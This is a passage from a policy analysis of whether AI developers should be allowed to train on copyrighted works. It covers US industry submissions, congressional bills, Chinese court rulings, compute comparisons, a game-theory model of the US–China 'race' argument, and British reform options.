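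4. monitor domestic policy debates and litigation, and weigh in where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

OpenAI did not ask Congress for an exemption, although it had complained that American law lacks one. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* describes the proposals as seeking immunity from copyright lawsuits, which overstates them. Complete Music Update, a music trade publication, took the fourth request to mean that OpenAI wanted the president to intervene if the courts seemed likely to reject fair use, which fits the text better. OpenAI also promised a strategy that would protect creators' interests, but none of the four requests would help them.

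In a passage on a different subject, OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that held for data alone, losing nine tenths of the training data would reduce a model's intelligence by about 22 times as much as losing one tenth. The damage from a ruling against fair use would therefore depend heavily on how much data developers could still buy or use freely, and OpenAI gave no estimate of that.

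### Google's submission

Google made a milder case in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed the same day, which has one paragraph on copyright in twelve pages. Google wrote that fair use and text and data mining exceptions let developers train on publicly available material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and avoid negotiations that are often "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy". Its example was AI systems that search scientific papers for new hypotheses.

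Google's argument about copyright concerns the cost of making deals. Google opened the document by describing a global AI competition and saying that policy would determine its outcome, but its paragraph on copyright does not mention China, which comes up only in a later passage about patents. The complaint that negotiations are "lengthy" is different from the complaint that they are "imbalanced". Long negotiations waste money that neither side receives. If imbalanced negotiations lead to a high price, the owner receives that money, which may help to recover the first-copy cost.

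A month earlier, Google (2025) had tied copyright to national success more directly in a response to the British government, calling a supportive copyright framework "one strong predictor" of leadership in AI and citing Japan and Singapore as examples. These are odd examples, because neither country is home to a leading developer of general-purpose models.

Both companies also belong to AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. In its submission, the coalition credited existing American copyright law with securing the country's competitiveness. The developers thus agreed that the law already allowed training and that the government should keep it that way.

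### Matthew Sag's version

Matthew Sag, the law professor who had developed the theory of non-expressive use, made the strongest scholarly version of this argument. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), he mentioned China only briefly, saying that Chinese law would change almost at once if the Communist Party found copyright an obstacle to its AI ambitions. He was more concerned about Singapore, Israel and Japan.

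Sag argues that trained models generally do not replicate the expressive details of the works they learned from, so they are not legally copies. A developer therefore needs fair use only during training. If American courts ruled against training, a company could train in Singapore and serve American customers from there, or bring the finished model home. The United States would lose its training industry without stopping AI. At the time, plaintiffs in more than thirty American lawsuits were seeking injunctions, billions of dollars and in some cases the destruction of models.

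This version does not depend on guesses about Chinese practice, but it has other weaknesses. The Munich court later found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, and duties attached to selling a model, like those in the EU's AI Act, are meant to apply wherever the developer trains it. Complete Music Update reports that copyright industries were already lobbying for such rules in 2025. An American company that trains a model in Singapore also still owns it. The United States would lose data centres and perhaps some engineers, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than losing the AI race to China.

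Sag also argued that licensing cannot replace fair use. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sag assumed that the *New York Times* prints fifty pages a day with 4,000 words on each, which he thought was probably far too generous. At that rate, the newspaper would print about 1.82 million tokens a week and need some 158,500 years to reach 15 trillion.

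The calculation shows that no single publisher could supply a leading model. It is weaker evidence about the cost of licensing, which depends mainly on how many owners a developer must deal with. One contract can cover a publisher's whole archive, while a million personal websites might require a million contracts for much less text. Sag acknowledged that licences have a "niche but crucial role" in supplying high-quality material that developers cannot otherwise access.

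If the courts rejected fair use, he wanted Congress to restore it or pass a specific exemption. He saw no way to do this by executive action or agency rules.

### The race argument in five premises

Taken together, the submissions contain an argument with five premises:

1. Chinese developers can train on any data they like.
2. Access to protected works decides which country leads in AI.
3. Licences cannot supply those works.
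4. An exemption at home improves the country's position relative to China.
5. The gain from that improvement outweighs the loss to creators.

If all five premises are true, the government should exempt training. But only those about licences (3) and creators' losses (5) concern copyright's purpose. They correspond to the two questions that any exemption raises under the incentive rationale.

The premises about China's data, the importance of the works and the country's relative position (1, 2 and 4) would apply to any kind of property. Electricity also helps decide who leads in AI, and the Chinese state can direct it to developers, so the same reasoning would let American developers take electricity without paying the utilities. But OpenAI used the AI race to argue for free use of copyrighted works only. For infrastructure, it asked for tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and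 priority orders for turbines and transformers, and suppliers would still be paid under all of these.

The premise about licences might explain the difference, since a data centre has a few dozen suppliers and a training set has millions. That would be a good reason to let developers copy without asking, but not necessarily without paying. A government could allow the copying, charge developers a levy, and distribute the money among copyright owners.

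Both companies also wrote that training barely affects copyright owners, which weakens the case for weighing gains against losses. If that is true, training has a strong claim to be fair use whatever China does. The companies need national security as a separate argument only if creators lose something substantial, and neither company estimated that loss.

An exemption would also have helped American developers less than talk of a "race" suggests, because they were already training on protected works while the lawsuits went on. It would mostly have preserved that access. Its value was the harm of an adverse ruling multiplied by the chance of one, plus the legal costs saved.

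Other submissions used more military language. The GenAI Collective (2025) urged the government to treat data as a strategic asset in "the AI arms race", citing a survey and interviews in which members of its network named access to data as the greatest bottleneck. This gives some support to the premise that data decides who leads, but it comes from people who want more data, and it concerns data in general rather than copyrighted works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* draws on a paper about copyright and "great power competition". China's developers probably do not have unrestricted data, because China has its own rules on training data.

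### Replies from authors, publishers and studios

More than 400 actors, musicians, directors and executives, including Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Guillermo del Toro, responded within days in an open letter to the White House. According to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*, the signatories accused the two companies of wanting to "freely exploit" creative industries despite having ample money to pay. They said that arts and entertainment support 2.3 million American jobs and $229 billion in annual wages, and that films and music give the country influence abroad.

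The wage figure measures the size of the industry but doesn't show how much of it unpaid training puts at risk. The point about influence abroad is a better answer to the race argument, which is about national power, because creative work contributes to that power too.

The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, relied on the incentive argument. It quoted the Constitution's clause on promoting progress and objected that generative models often produce material that substitutes for the works used to train them. A ban on unlicensed training would reduce that competition only indirectly. In a later submission, the Copyright Alliance (2025) used the AI race argument. It argued that if high-quality data is a "national strategic asset", as the administration was by then calling it, then so are the human works that make up much of it, and they deserve as much protection as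 patented chip technology. This reply is effective against anyone who believes that protected works decide who leads in AI, because a country that needs good training data also needs people to keep producing it. It is a stronger argument for paying for future works than for those already published.

Authors were divided. In the same consultation, the Authors Alliance (2025) defended fair use as the most important part of the balance between owners' control and new technology. The novelist David Baldacci took the opposite view at a Senate hearing that July. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that when Baldacci learned a chatbot could generate storylines like his, he felt that someone had stolen everything he had ever created.

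OpenAI defended its position on the grounds of public access to knowledge. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane said that children in rural Kansas and in Compton, California, should get the same access to information. But a licence fee would harm those children only if it made chatbots noticeably worse or more expensive, and public libraries offer free access to books they have paid for.

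### The Action Plan and the president's remarks

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, was generally friendly to developers but took no position on whether training is fair use. Georgetown Law suggests that the studios may have fought the AI industry to a draw, noting that the entertainment lobby spent more than $74.7 million on lobbying and political donations in 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* gives limits on executive authority as a possible reason for this silence. Sag had made the same legal point in March. Trump nevertheless stated an opinion on the law the day the plan was published.

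In a speech transcribed in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Pres. Trump supports fair use in AI training* (2025), Trump said it was "not doable" to run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book. He added that "China's not doing it" and that America had to be able to "play by the same set of rules". These remarks cover the premises about licences and Chinese data. He also compared training to a person reading a book and learning from it, though he said that AI could not copy or plagiarise an article.

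The comparison with reading is a weak argument against payment, because readers normally buy the book or borrow a copy that a library bought. Trump also spoke of thousands of contract negotiations "for every time we use AI", but a developer would negotiate training licences before building a model, and one agreement could cover every later use of it.

The government was divided on the law. In May the Copyright Office said that whether training is fair use depends on the facts of each case, and the administration tried to remove the Office's head soon after, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

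### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) sent Congress a National Policy Framework for AI, a set of recommendations for legislation. In it, the administration said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, acknowledged that others disagree, and supported leaving the matter to the courts. It recommended that Congress do nothing that would affect how judges resolve the matter. The section on intellectual property does not mention China or national security.

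The same section suggests that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate payment from AI companies collectively, without antitrust liability. Competing publishers that agree on a common price would normally risk a price-fixing case. Collective negotiation could deal with the main problem that Google and Sag raised. For example, one body might license 100,000 books, each worth 20 to a developer, in a negotiation costing 500,000. The negotiating cost would then be 5 per book, down from 50 in the earlier example, which would leave room for a fee.

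This invitation is hard to reconcile with the president's statement eight months earlier that licensing is not doable. But the White House added that such a law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". What the owners' body could charge would therefore depend on the courts. If they hold that training is fair use, the body can sell only what developers cannot lawfully copy themselves, such as paywalled archives. If they hold that it is not, the body can charge for the right to train.

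OpenAI got much of what it had wanted from the framework. The White House recommended overriding state laws on AI development and making federal datasets available for training. It also wasn't entirely neutral about the courts, since in September the Department of Justice filed its brief supporting OpenAI.

### Bills on disclosure and consent

Congress meanwhile considered helping owners to find out whether developers had used their works. The main bill is the TRAIN Act, which Senators Peter Welch, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff, two Democrats and two Republicans, reintroduced in July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would add a subpoena procedure to the Copyright Act, modelled on one used against internet piracy. It would work as follows:

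1. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on a work asks a federal district court to issue a subpoena.
2. The developer must hand over copies of the works or records good enough to identify them.
3. The owner keeps the material confidential and may use it only to protect the owner's rights.

BillTrack50 (2026) notes that the House version also covers anyone who substantially modifies a model and helps curate or use its training data, and that it provides for sanctions against owners who request subpoenas in bad faith.

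The bill's subpoena procedure would help publishers in Like Company's position prove that a developer trained on their articles, but it would not make training unlawful or set a fee. Welch told Publishers Weekly (*Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent*, 2025) that creators should be able to learn of the use and "get compensated", but compensation would still depend on a court rejecting fair use. Google had already asked the government to oppose disclosure rules that reveal trade secrets or help adversaries. The bill's confidentiality rule partly addresses that objection, and a subpoena about particular works would reveal less than publishing a whole training set.

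Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House on 22 January 2026, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Another obstacle, according to Chen, is that Trump might veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Three other proposals would go further by making developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material, according to Giella. They are the COPIED Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft by Blackburn. Blackburn released her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House framework. The draft generally follows the administration's priorities but differs on copyright, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

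In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Edward Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued that the national interest was a reason for Congress to wait. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and advised Congress to let the courts decide first. He thought that training can be fair use but that some training might not be, for instance where a model routinely reproduces protected works. Unlike an exemption, this approach leaves developers exposed to damages if they lose in court, though they can keep training without licences in the meantime unless a court orders them to stop.

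Members agreed more easily on other subjects. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) reports that members of both parties at a House hearing on 30 June 2026 supported blocking foreign piracy sites and restricting AI imitations of people's voices and faces. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, which deals with such imitations. On training, Sean Astin, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told the hearing that "opt-out isn't consent", while a software industry representative warned against laws that would restrict legitimate technology.

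By late November 2026 Congress had enacted none of the training bills. The Congressional Research Service concluded that month that existing legal doctrine still governed AI and copyright. Giella lists the options for 2027 as mandatory licences, voluntary or collective licensing, compulsory licences, opt-outs, or continuing to leave the matter to the courts. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January.

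## China's rules on training data and the arms race comparison

Chinese law gives developers less freedom to copy than Japanese law does, and probably less than American law does. OpenAI told the White House that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, which is wrong as a description of Chinese law but may be closer to what happens in practice.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

In July 2023 several Chinese ministries issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Under Article 7, which Digital Policy Alert's *China* gives in English, providers training models must use data and underlying models from legitimate sources, must not infringe other people's intellectual property, and need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. The article doesn't define infringement, so whether unlicensed training infringes copyright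 depends on copyright law.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They exclude research and development, and business applications that the public cannot use. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house therefore has no duties under Article 7, although copyright law still applies to it.

China's cybersecurity standards committee added detail in a February 2024 technical document, in which it told providers to put someone in charge of intellectual property, check training material for infringement risks before using it, and leave out material with known problems. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. No federal statute requires American developers to do any of this. China has not yet passed a dedicated AI law, according to Global Times' *China's top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026).

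### The Ultraman cases

The best-known Chinese rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee, Shanghai Xinchuanghua, sued two AI services. The first case, in Guangzhou, was against a website whose image generator drew Ultraman on request. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the court found that the site had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation and awarded 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,400. Mondaq's *An AI company generated Ultraman pictures were found liable of copyright infringement* reports that the court also ordered the site to ensure that ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. The court refused Xinchuanghua's request to have the Ultraman images deleted from the training data because the site had used another company's model and had not trained it.

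The second case, in Hangzhou, dealt more directly with training. The defendant ran a platform where users could build LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an existing image generator a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted its settings and generated new images, which the platform displayed on its recommendation pages. According to Hogan Lovells, the platform argued that it only hosted other people's open-source models and supplied neither the pictures nor the prompts. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded Xinchuanghua 30,000 of the 300,000 yuan it had asked for. The intermediate court upheld the ruling that December.

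In November 2025, a Shanghai district court decided the city's first copyright case about an AI model, which concerned characters from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, according to 财联社's *大模型“吃”了全网的语料 “合理使用”与侵权的边界如何划清？* (2026).

None of these rulings decides whether a company may train a general model on novels without a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light* notes this about the Guangzhou case, which the court decided on the basis of outputs. Like the Munich judgments on song lyrics, the Chinese rulings mainly protect works famous enough for a model to reproduce recognisably. The awards are also so small that a developer could pay hundreds of them with little effect on its finances, although filtering the outputs may cost it more.

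### What the Supreme People's Court left open

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued its first rules for AI disputes, a set of 24 articles. The court declined to settle whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without a license. Li Jian, the judge who heads its intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions on the question differed too widely, according to *最高法发布重要《意见》* (孟, 2026).

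*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises the disagreement set out in the court's explanatory notes. One camp wanted to treat training as fair use, or as no infringement. It compared training to human learning, said that training doesn't interfere with a work's normal use, and warned that negotiating with huge numbers of scattered owners would cost too much. Google and President Trump had made much the same arguments in Washington.

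The other camp replied that models can reproduce works or generate competing ones, and that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment. It added that the fair use provisions in Chinese copyright law cannot be read to cover training. If that is right, a Chinese developer has a weaker defence than an American one, because American judges can apply the four fair use factors to a new use without waiting for the legislature.

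For now, China's top court plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). Developers in China and the United States are therefore training under unsettled law, because China's top court has left the question to later cases and Congress has left it to the courts.

China's new rules help owners prove infringement. An owner must first show that the AI system generated the disputed output and that the output is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringing must then produce evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. A novelist whose book leaves no recognisable trace in the outputs therefore can't use the rule. The American TRAIN Act would let owners subpoena similar information without first showing a similar output.

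It is hard to establish how much of this developers obey. 游 (2026), an intellectual property lawyer, predicts in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* that training data will remain a black box. He is writing about faces and voices, where he thinks full compliance is close to impossible, but a developer with unlicensed books has the same reason to keep quiet about them. But lawyers are at least advising clients to take the risk seriously. 蔡 and 邱 (2026), for example, offer model developers a compliance checklist in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*.

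It seems that Chinese law restricts training data but weak enforcement leaves developers much of the freedom the law takes away. Matthew Sag pointed out that Beijing could also legalise training quickly if it wished. Yet nobody has shown that Chinese developers can get protected works that American developers cannot.

### Shadow libraries in both countries

AI companies in both China and the United States have obtained pirated books. In a 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that interprets images and documents, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. American court records show that Meta downloaded books from the same site and that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries.

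Developers in the two countries were therefore drawing on overlapping collections, but their later legal costs differed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which 财联社 calls the largest known settlement in an American copyright case, while the two Ultraman awards totaled less than $6,000. By sparing American developers such bills, an exemption would improve their finances more than their access to books.

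### Computing power and algorithms

The gap in AI between the two countries has followed their access to chips much more closely than their copyright rules, which suggests that access to copyrighted works does not decide which country leads.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on four buildings, calculated that these could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about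 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range.

One site could be unrepresentative, but chip production also shows a large gap. Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). A longer report by Epoch AI attributes much of the shortfall to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need a lot of. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

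China has one clear physical advantage, electricity (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It has also partly made up for its chip shortage with smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against all three, and Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as an upper figure. Neither article attributes the longer lead to books or newspapers.

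These dates matter because forecasts of the race have been unreliable. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year, leaving total computing capacity as America's remaining advantage. The forecast about capacity has held up better than the forecast of parity.

Algorithms matter at least as much as chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually estimate, though he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims don't clearly show that data is unimportant, because part of what people count as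 algorithmic progress is better selection and preparation of data, and even a clever algorithm needs data to learn from.

Kaplan also describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which follows text prediction and teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Novels and news articles contribute mainly to text prediction. The more of a model's ability comes from practice on problems with checkable answers, the less an extra million novels is likely to add.

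### What books and newspapers add

The relevant measure for an exemption is how much a developer gains by adding protected works to everything it can already use. Few public experiments measure this, and they use much smaller models than commercial ones.

In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa and colleagues compared Norwegian language models trained with and without collections that publishers control. Books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. If that result carries over to larger models, history books and journalism are more useful to developers than the novels at the centre of much of the copyright dispute. English models would probably gain less from a national library's newspapers, though, because Norwegian has less text online.

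In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues asked how far a developer could get without unlicensed works. They collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained two models with seven billion parameters each. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which dated from 2023 and were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. Developers can evidently build a decent model this way, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same collection would support a leading model in 2026, which needs far more text.

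Neither result rules out that protected works matter, but both make it hard to believe that a country would lose its lead by paying for them, especially since developers could still use the works they paid for.

### What makes an arms race

In an arms race, one country's weapons make the other less safe. If one country builds missiles, the other builds more to restore the balance, and both may end up poorer without being safer. Both can see this but still find it dangerous to stop alone.

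Competition in AI may well resemble an arms race. If models help to design weapons or break into computer networks, a rival's better model is a threat. But that doesn't make every input to AI a weapon. Data, unlike missiles and chips, is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of it doesn't prevent another's. Export controls can slow a rival down by keeping chips out of its hands, but training a model on a novel in California leaves the novel just as available to a developer in Hangzhou.

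An American exemption takes nothing away from Chinese developers, who can copy the same American novels whatever Congress decides. American developers can also copy Chinese novels. The exemption can improve America's position only by giving American developers works they would otherwise go without. Foreign companies would gain some of that benefit too whenever they trained on the American models' answers.

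### A two-country table

A simple game with invented figures shows when the race argument works. A country that lets its developers train freely on protected works gains an advantage worth 5 over a rival that requires licences, and the rival falls behind by the same amount. The country's own creators lose 3 from the exemption. Each cell of the table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

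| | China requires licences | China exempts training |
|---|---|---|
| **United States requires licences** | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
| **United States exempts training** | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by exempting, since +2 is better than 0 and −3 is better than −5. The same is true for China, so both exempt. Neither gains on the other, and creators in both countries lose 3. Both countries would prefer the top left cell, where neither exempts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race. Countries usually try to escape it by agreement.

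The result depends on the advantage being larger than the creators' loss. Suppose China already ignores copyright, as OpenAI believed. The best American reply then varies with the value of the extra data:

| Advantage from the extra data | Result if the US requires licences | Result if the US exempts | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | Require licences |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | Either |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | Exempt |

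Even if China enforced no rules on training data, that would not settle whether the United States should adopt a copyright exemption. An exemption's strategic value comes only from the works that American developers could neither license nor replace. That value is much smaller than the value of all protected works, and the evidence on chips and algorithms suggests that it is modest.

When the data is valuable, the United States does better by allowing the copying and charging developers a levy than by either allowing it without payment or forbidding it. Suppose the levy reduces the creators' loss from 3 to 1 but weakens developers' position by 0.5, because they have less to spend on chips. The American result is then −1.5, compared with −3 under an unpaid exemption.

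The game leaves out the public benefit of better models, which would exist even without a rival. It also leaves out what American authors lose from Chinese training on their work, because no American rule on domestic copying changes that loss.

### When a small advantage might matter

Defenders of exemptions can answer that the game is too static. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that people increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation of AI systems. A slightly better model might therefore speed up work on its successor. If free data gives a lead of 2 per cent and each generation multiplies that lead by 1.3, it exceeds 7 per cent after five generations. If the lead instead shrinks by a fifth each generation because rivals learn from published methods and copied outputs, less than 1 per cent remains after five.

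Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, and people who expect leads to compound can reasonably worry about small ones. But compounding would also magnify an advantage in chips or algorithms, so a government that can make only a limited political effort would still gain more by directing it at the larger advantage.

Legal uncertainty is a more practical worry. Anthropic could survive paying $1.5 billion, but a start-up could not, and investors may refuse to fund one that has trained on millions of unlicensed books. This could leave the field to a few rich companies. An exemption would remove the risk, but so would a fixed price, which investors can budget for. Chinese investors face a similar risk until their top court settles the question, although awards there have been small enough to ignore.

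### Moving the training abroad

Developers can also move training abroad, as Sag warned. Chinese companies have shown that developers will do this if they have a strong enough reason. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign cloud computing power that China rents at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. But these companies went abroad for chips they couldn't get at home at any price, whereas an American developer would be going to avoid a fee or a lawsuit.

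A developer that moved training abroad to avoid American copyright law would have to move more than the final training run. Assembling the training data also involves copying, and any copying done in California would still fall under American law. The developer would also need enough chips and electricity at the new site, because the largest American data centres can't be moved. If it brought the finished model back to the United States, it could still face claims over works the model had memorised, or legal obligations on selling the model like the EU's.

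Some developers would still benefit from moving their training abroad, which limits what copyright owners can charge. If training abroad would cost a company an extra $200 million in delays and higher prices, the company will not pay much more than that in total for American licences. Owners who know this have reason to ask for less. The threat of relocation is a good argument for moderate fees, but it justifies a fee of zero only if moving costs nothing.

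## Proposals in the United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom and Australia have both considered changing their copyright laws, partly to attract developers who want to move their training out of the United States. Both governments backed away from a plain exemption after creators objected. By late November 2026, the UK had no reform under way, and Australia was consulting on a scheme that would let developers train on copyrighted works without each owner's permission, in return for some kind of payment.

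### British plans from 2014 to 2024

British law has allowed some data mining since 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial, and a contract cannot override this right. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK usually needs a licence.

In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced that it would extend the exception to cover mining for any purpose. Copyright owners could still have charged for access, but they could not have opted out or charged separately for mining. The Office argued mainly from competitiveness, since Japan, Singapore and the EU already had exceptions and it wanted data-mining firms to choose Britain. Musicians, publishers and a House of Lords committee warned of damage to the creative industries, and ministers dropped the plan in February 2023. The Office then tried to get developers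 and owners to agree on a voluntary code, but gave up a year later.

The next government opened a new consultation in December 2024, offering four options. It preferred an opt-out exemption modelled on the EU's, with new transparency rules. Among people who answered through the online form, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in all cases and 3 per cent wanted the government's preferred option. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because creators' organisations had urged their members to respond, but they left ministers with very little visible support for that option.

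### The fight in the House of Lords

While ministers were consulting, the film director Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, used a data bill passing through Parliament to press for creators' rights. In January 2025 peers passed her amendments requiring developers who served the British market to follow UK copyright law wherever they trained their models, but the Commons removed them. Kidron then narrowed her demand to disclosure, and in May peers voted by 272 to 125 to make developers tell copyright owners which works they had used. The Commons rejected that too, and the two houses sent versions of the bill back and forth until June.

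Kidron argued for disclosure partly on the basis of incentives, since owners earn nothing from a right they cannot enforce. Ministers replied that they did not want to legislate piecemeal before studying the consultation. Peers eventually gave way, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 obliged the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic assessment of all four options.

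Both appeared in March 2026. The government no longer preferred the opt-out or any other option, and said it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would meet its objectives. It did not rule out a later exemption.

The UK has also not settled whether developers must disclose the copyrighted works they train on. *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition by Phelan published in April 2026, asked for a statutory duty to do so. It passed the 10,000 signatures that require a government response, and the government replied on 27 August. It said it was reviewing how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on transparency, and that the review would consider a statutory duty. It did not commit to a duty or a date. British copyright owners have the right to refuse commercial training on their work in the UK, but they still have no general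 way to find out whether anyone has trained on it.

### Market failures

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) identifies four market failures, or reasons why AI developers and copyright owners may reach a poor result if left to themselves.

- Works on the open web are public goods. Anyone can copy them without paying, which weakens the incentive to create new ones, though restricting access too tightly would limit the spread of knowledge.
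- Owners lack information. In one survey of artists, 22 per cent had identified their work as training material and 63 per cent did not know.
- Developers and owners fail to coordinate. Nobody wants to invest in technical standards or licensing systems that a court ruling could make obsolete.
- A few large developers dominate the market. They can weaken owners' bargaining position, and some have privileged access to social media posts that a small developer cannot get.

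An exemption would be poorly suited to most of these problems. It would worsen the public goods problem by removing a source of income, and it would not show owners how developers use their works. It would settle some of the legal uncertainty that prevents coordination, but a clear licensing rule would do the same. It might help small developers catch up on data, although they would still lack the large firms' chips and private collections.

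The cost of negotiating licensing deals remains the best economic argument for an exemption. The department attributes this cost partly to fragmented standards, since no common system shows who owns a work online and what the owner permits. Better standards would reduce the cost without abolishing the licensing fee.

### The four options

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compares leaving the law alone (Option 0) with three reforms.

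| Option | Licence needed to train commercially in the UK? | Copyright duties on models trained abroad | Expected effect on creators | Expected effect on the UK's AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Usually | None new | Depends on other countries and on technical barriers | Continued obstacle to training general-purpose models |
| 1. Licences in all cases | Yes | Must meet UK rules to be sold in the UK | Probably positive, unless developers withdraw | Higher costs, and no frontier training |
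| 2. Broad exemption | No, given lawful access | None | Somewhat negative | The most favourable, by an unknown amount |
| 3. Exemption with opt-out | Only where the owner has opted out | None, though transparency rules may apply | Could be positive or negative | Better than now, less favourable than Option 2 |

Under Option 0, liability for training depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court held that the imported model was not an infringing copy, and that ruling is now under appeal. As the law stands, a developer can train a model on British novels in the United States and sell it in Britain without owing the novelists a licence fee under UK law.

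Option 1 would close that gap with a condition on selling models, much as Kidron's first amendments would have done. Copyright owners would gain only if developers chose to pay for licences rather than leave the market. Copyright treaties oblige Britain to protect foreign authors too, so a developer might have to license works from around the world to earn revenue from one mid-sized market. The department found little evidence on how the cost of those licences would compare with the revenue. It cites Meta's refusal to release a Llama model in the EU in 2024, but adds that the EU's transparency rules have not driven developers out. A disclosure duty like the EU's therefore seems much less likely to make developers leave than a requirement to license every work used in training.

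For Option 2, the department assumed an exemption like Singapore's, with a lawful access condition and no opt-out. It expects copyright owners to lose licensing income and perhaps to add more technical barriers, which large publishers can afford more easily than freelancers can. Most of the lost income would go to developers outside the UK, which makes it a loss to the country. When the developer is British, its saving offsets the publisher's loss, and the country gains what the two would have spent on negotiations.

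Option 3 is hard to assess because nobody knows how many owners would opt out. If few did, the result would resemble the broad exemption, but if most did, it would resemble present law with the extra cost of marking works and checking datasets for reservations. Some developers told the consultation that opt-outs would leave them too little data to train in the UK, while many owners feared that reserving their rights would be too difficult. Both predictions could be right only if they applied to different works. For example, news publishers might opt out almost completely while illustrators, whose pictures circulate on other people's sites, did not.

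### What the department could put a number on

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives no monetary costs or benefits for any option. Its figures describe the industries and the possible gains from AI as a whole:

- AI adoption could raise British output by £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030.
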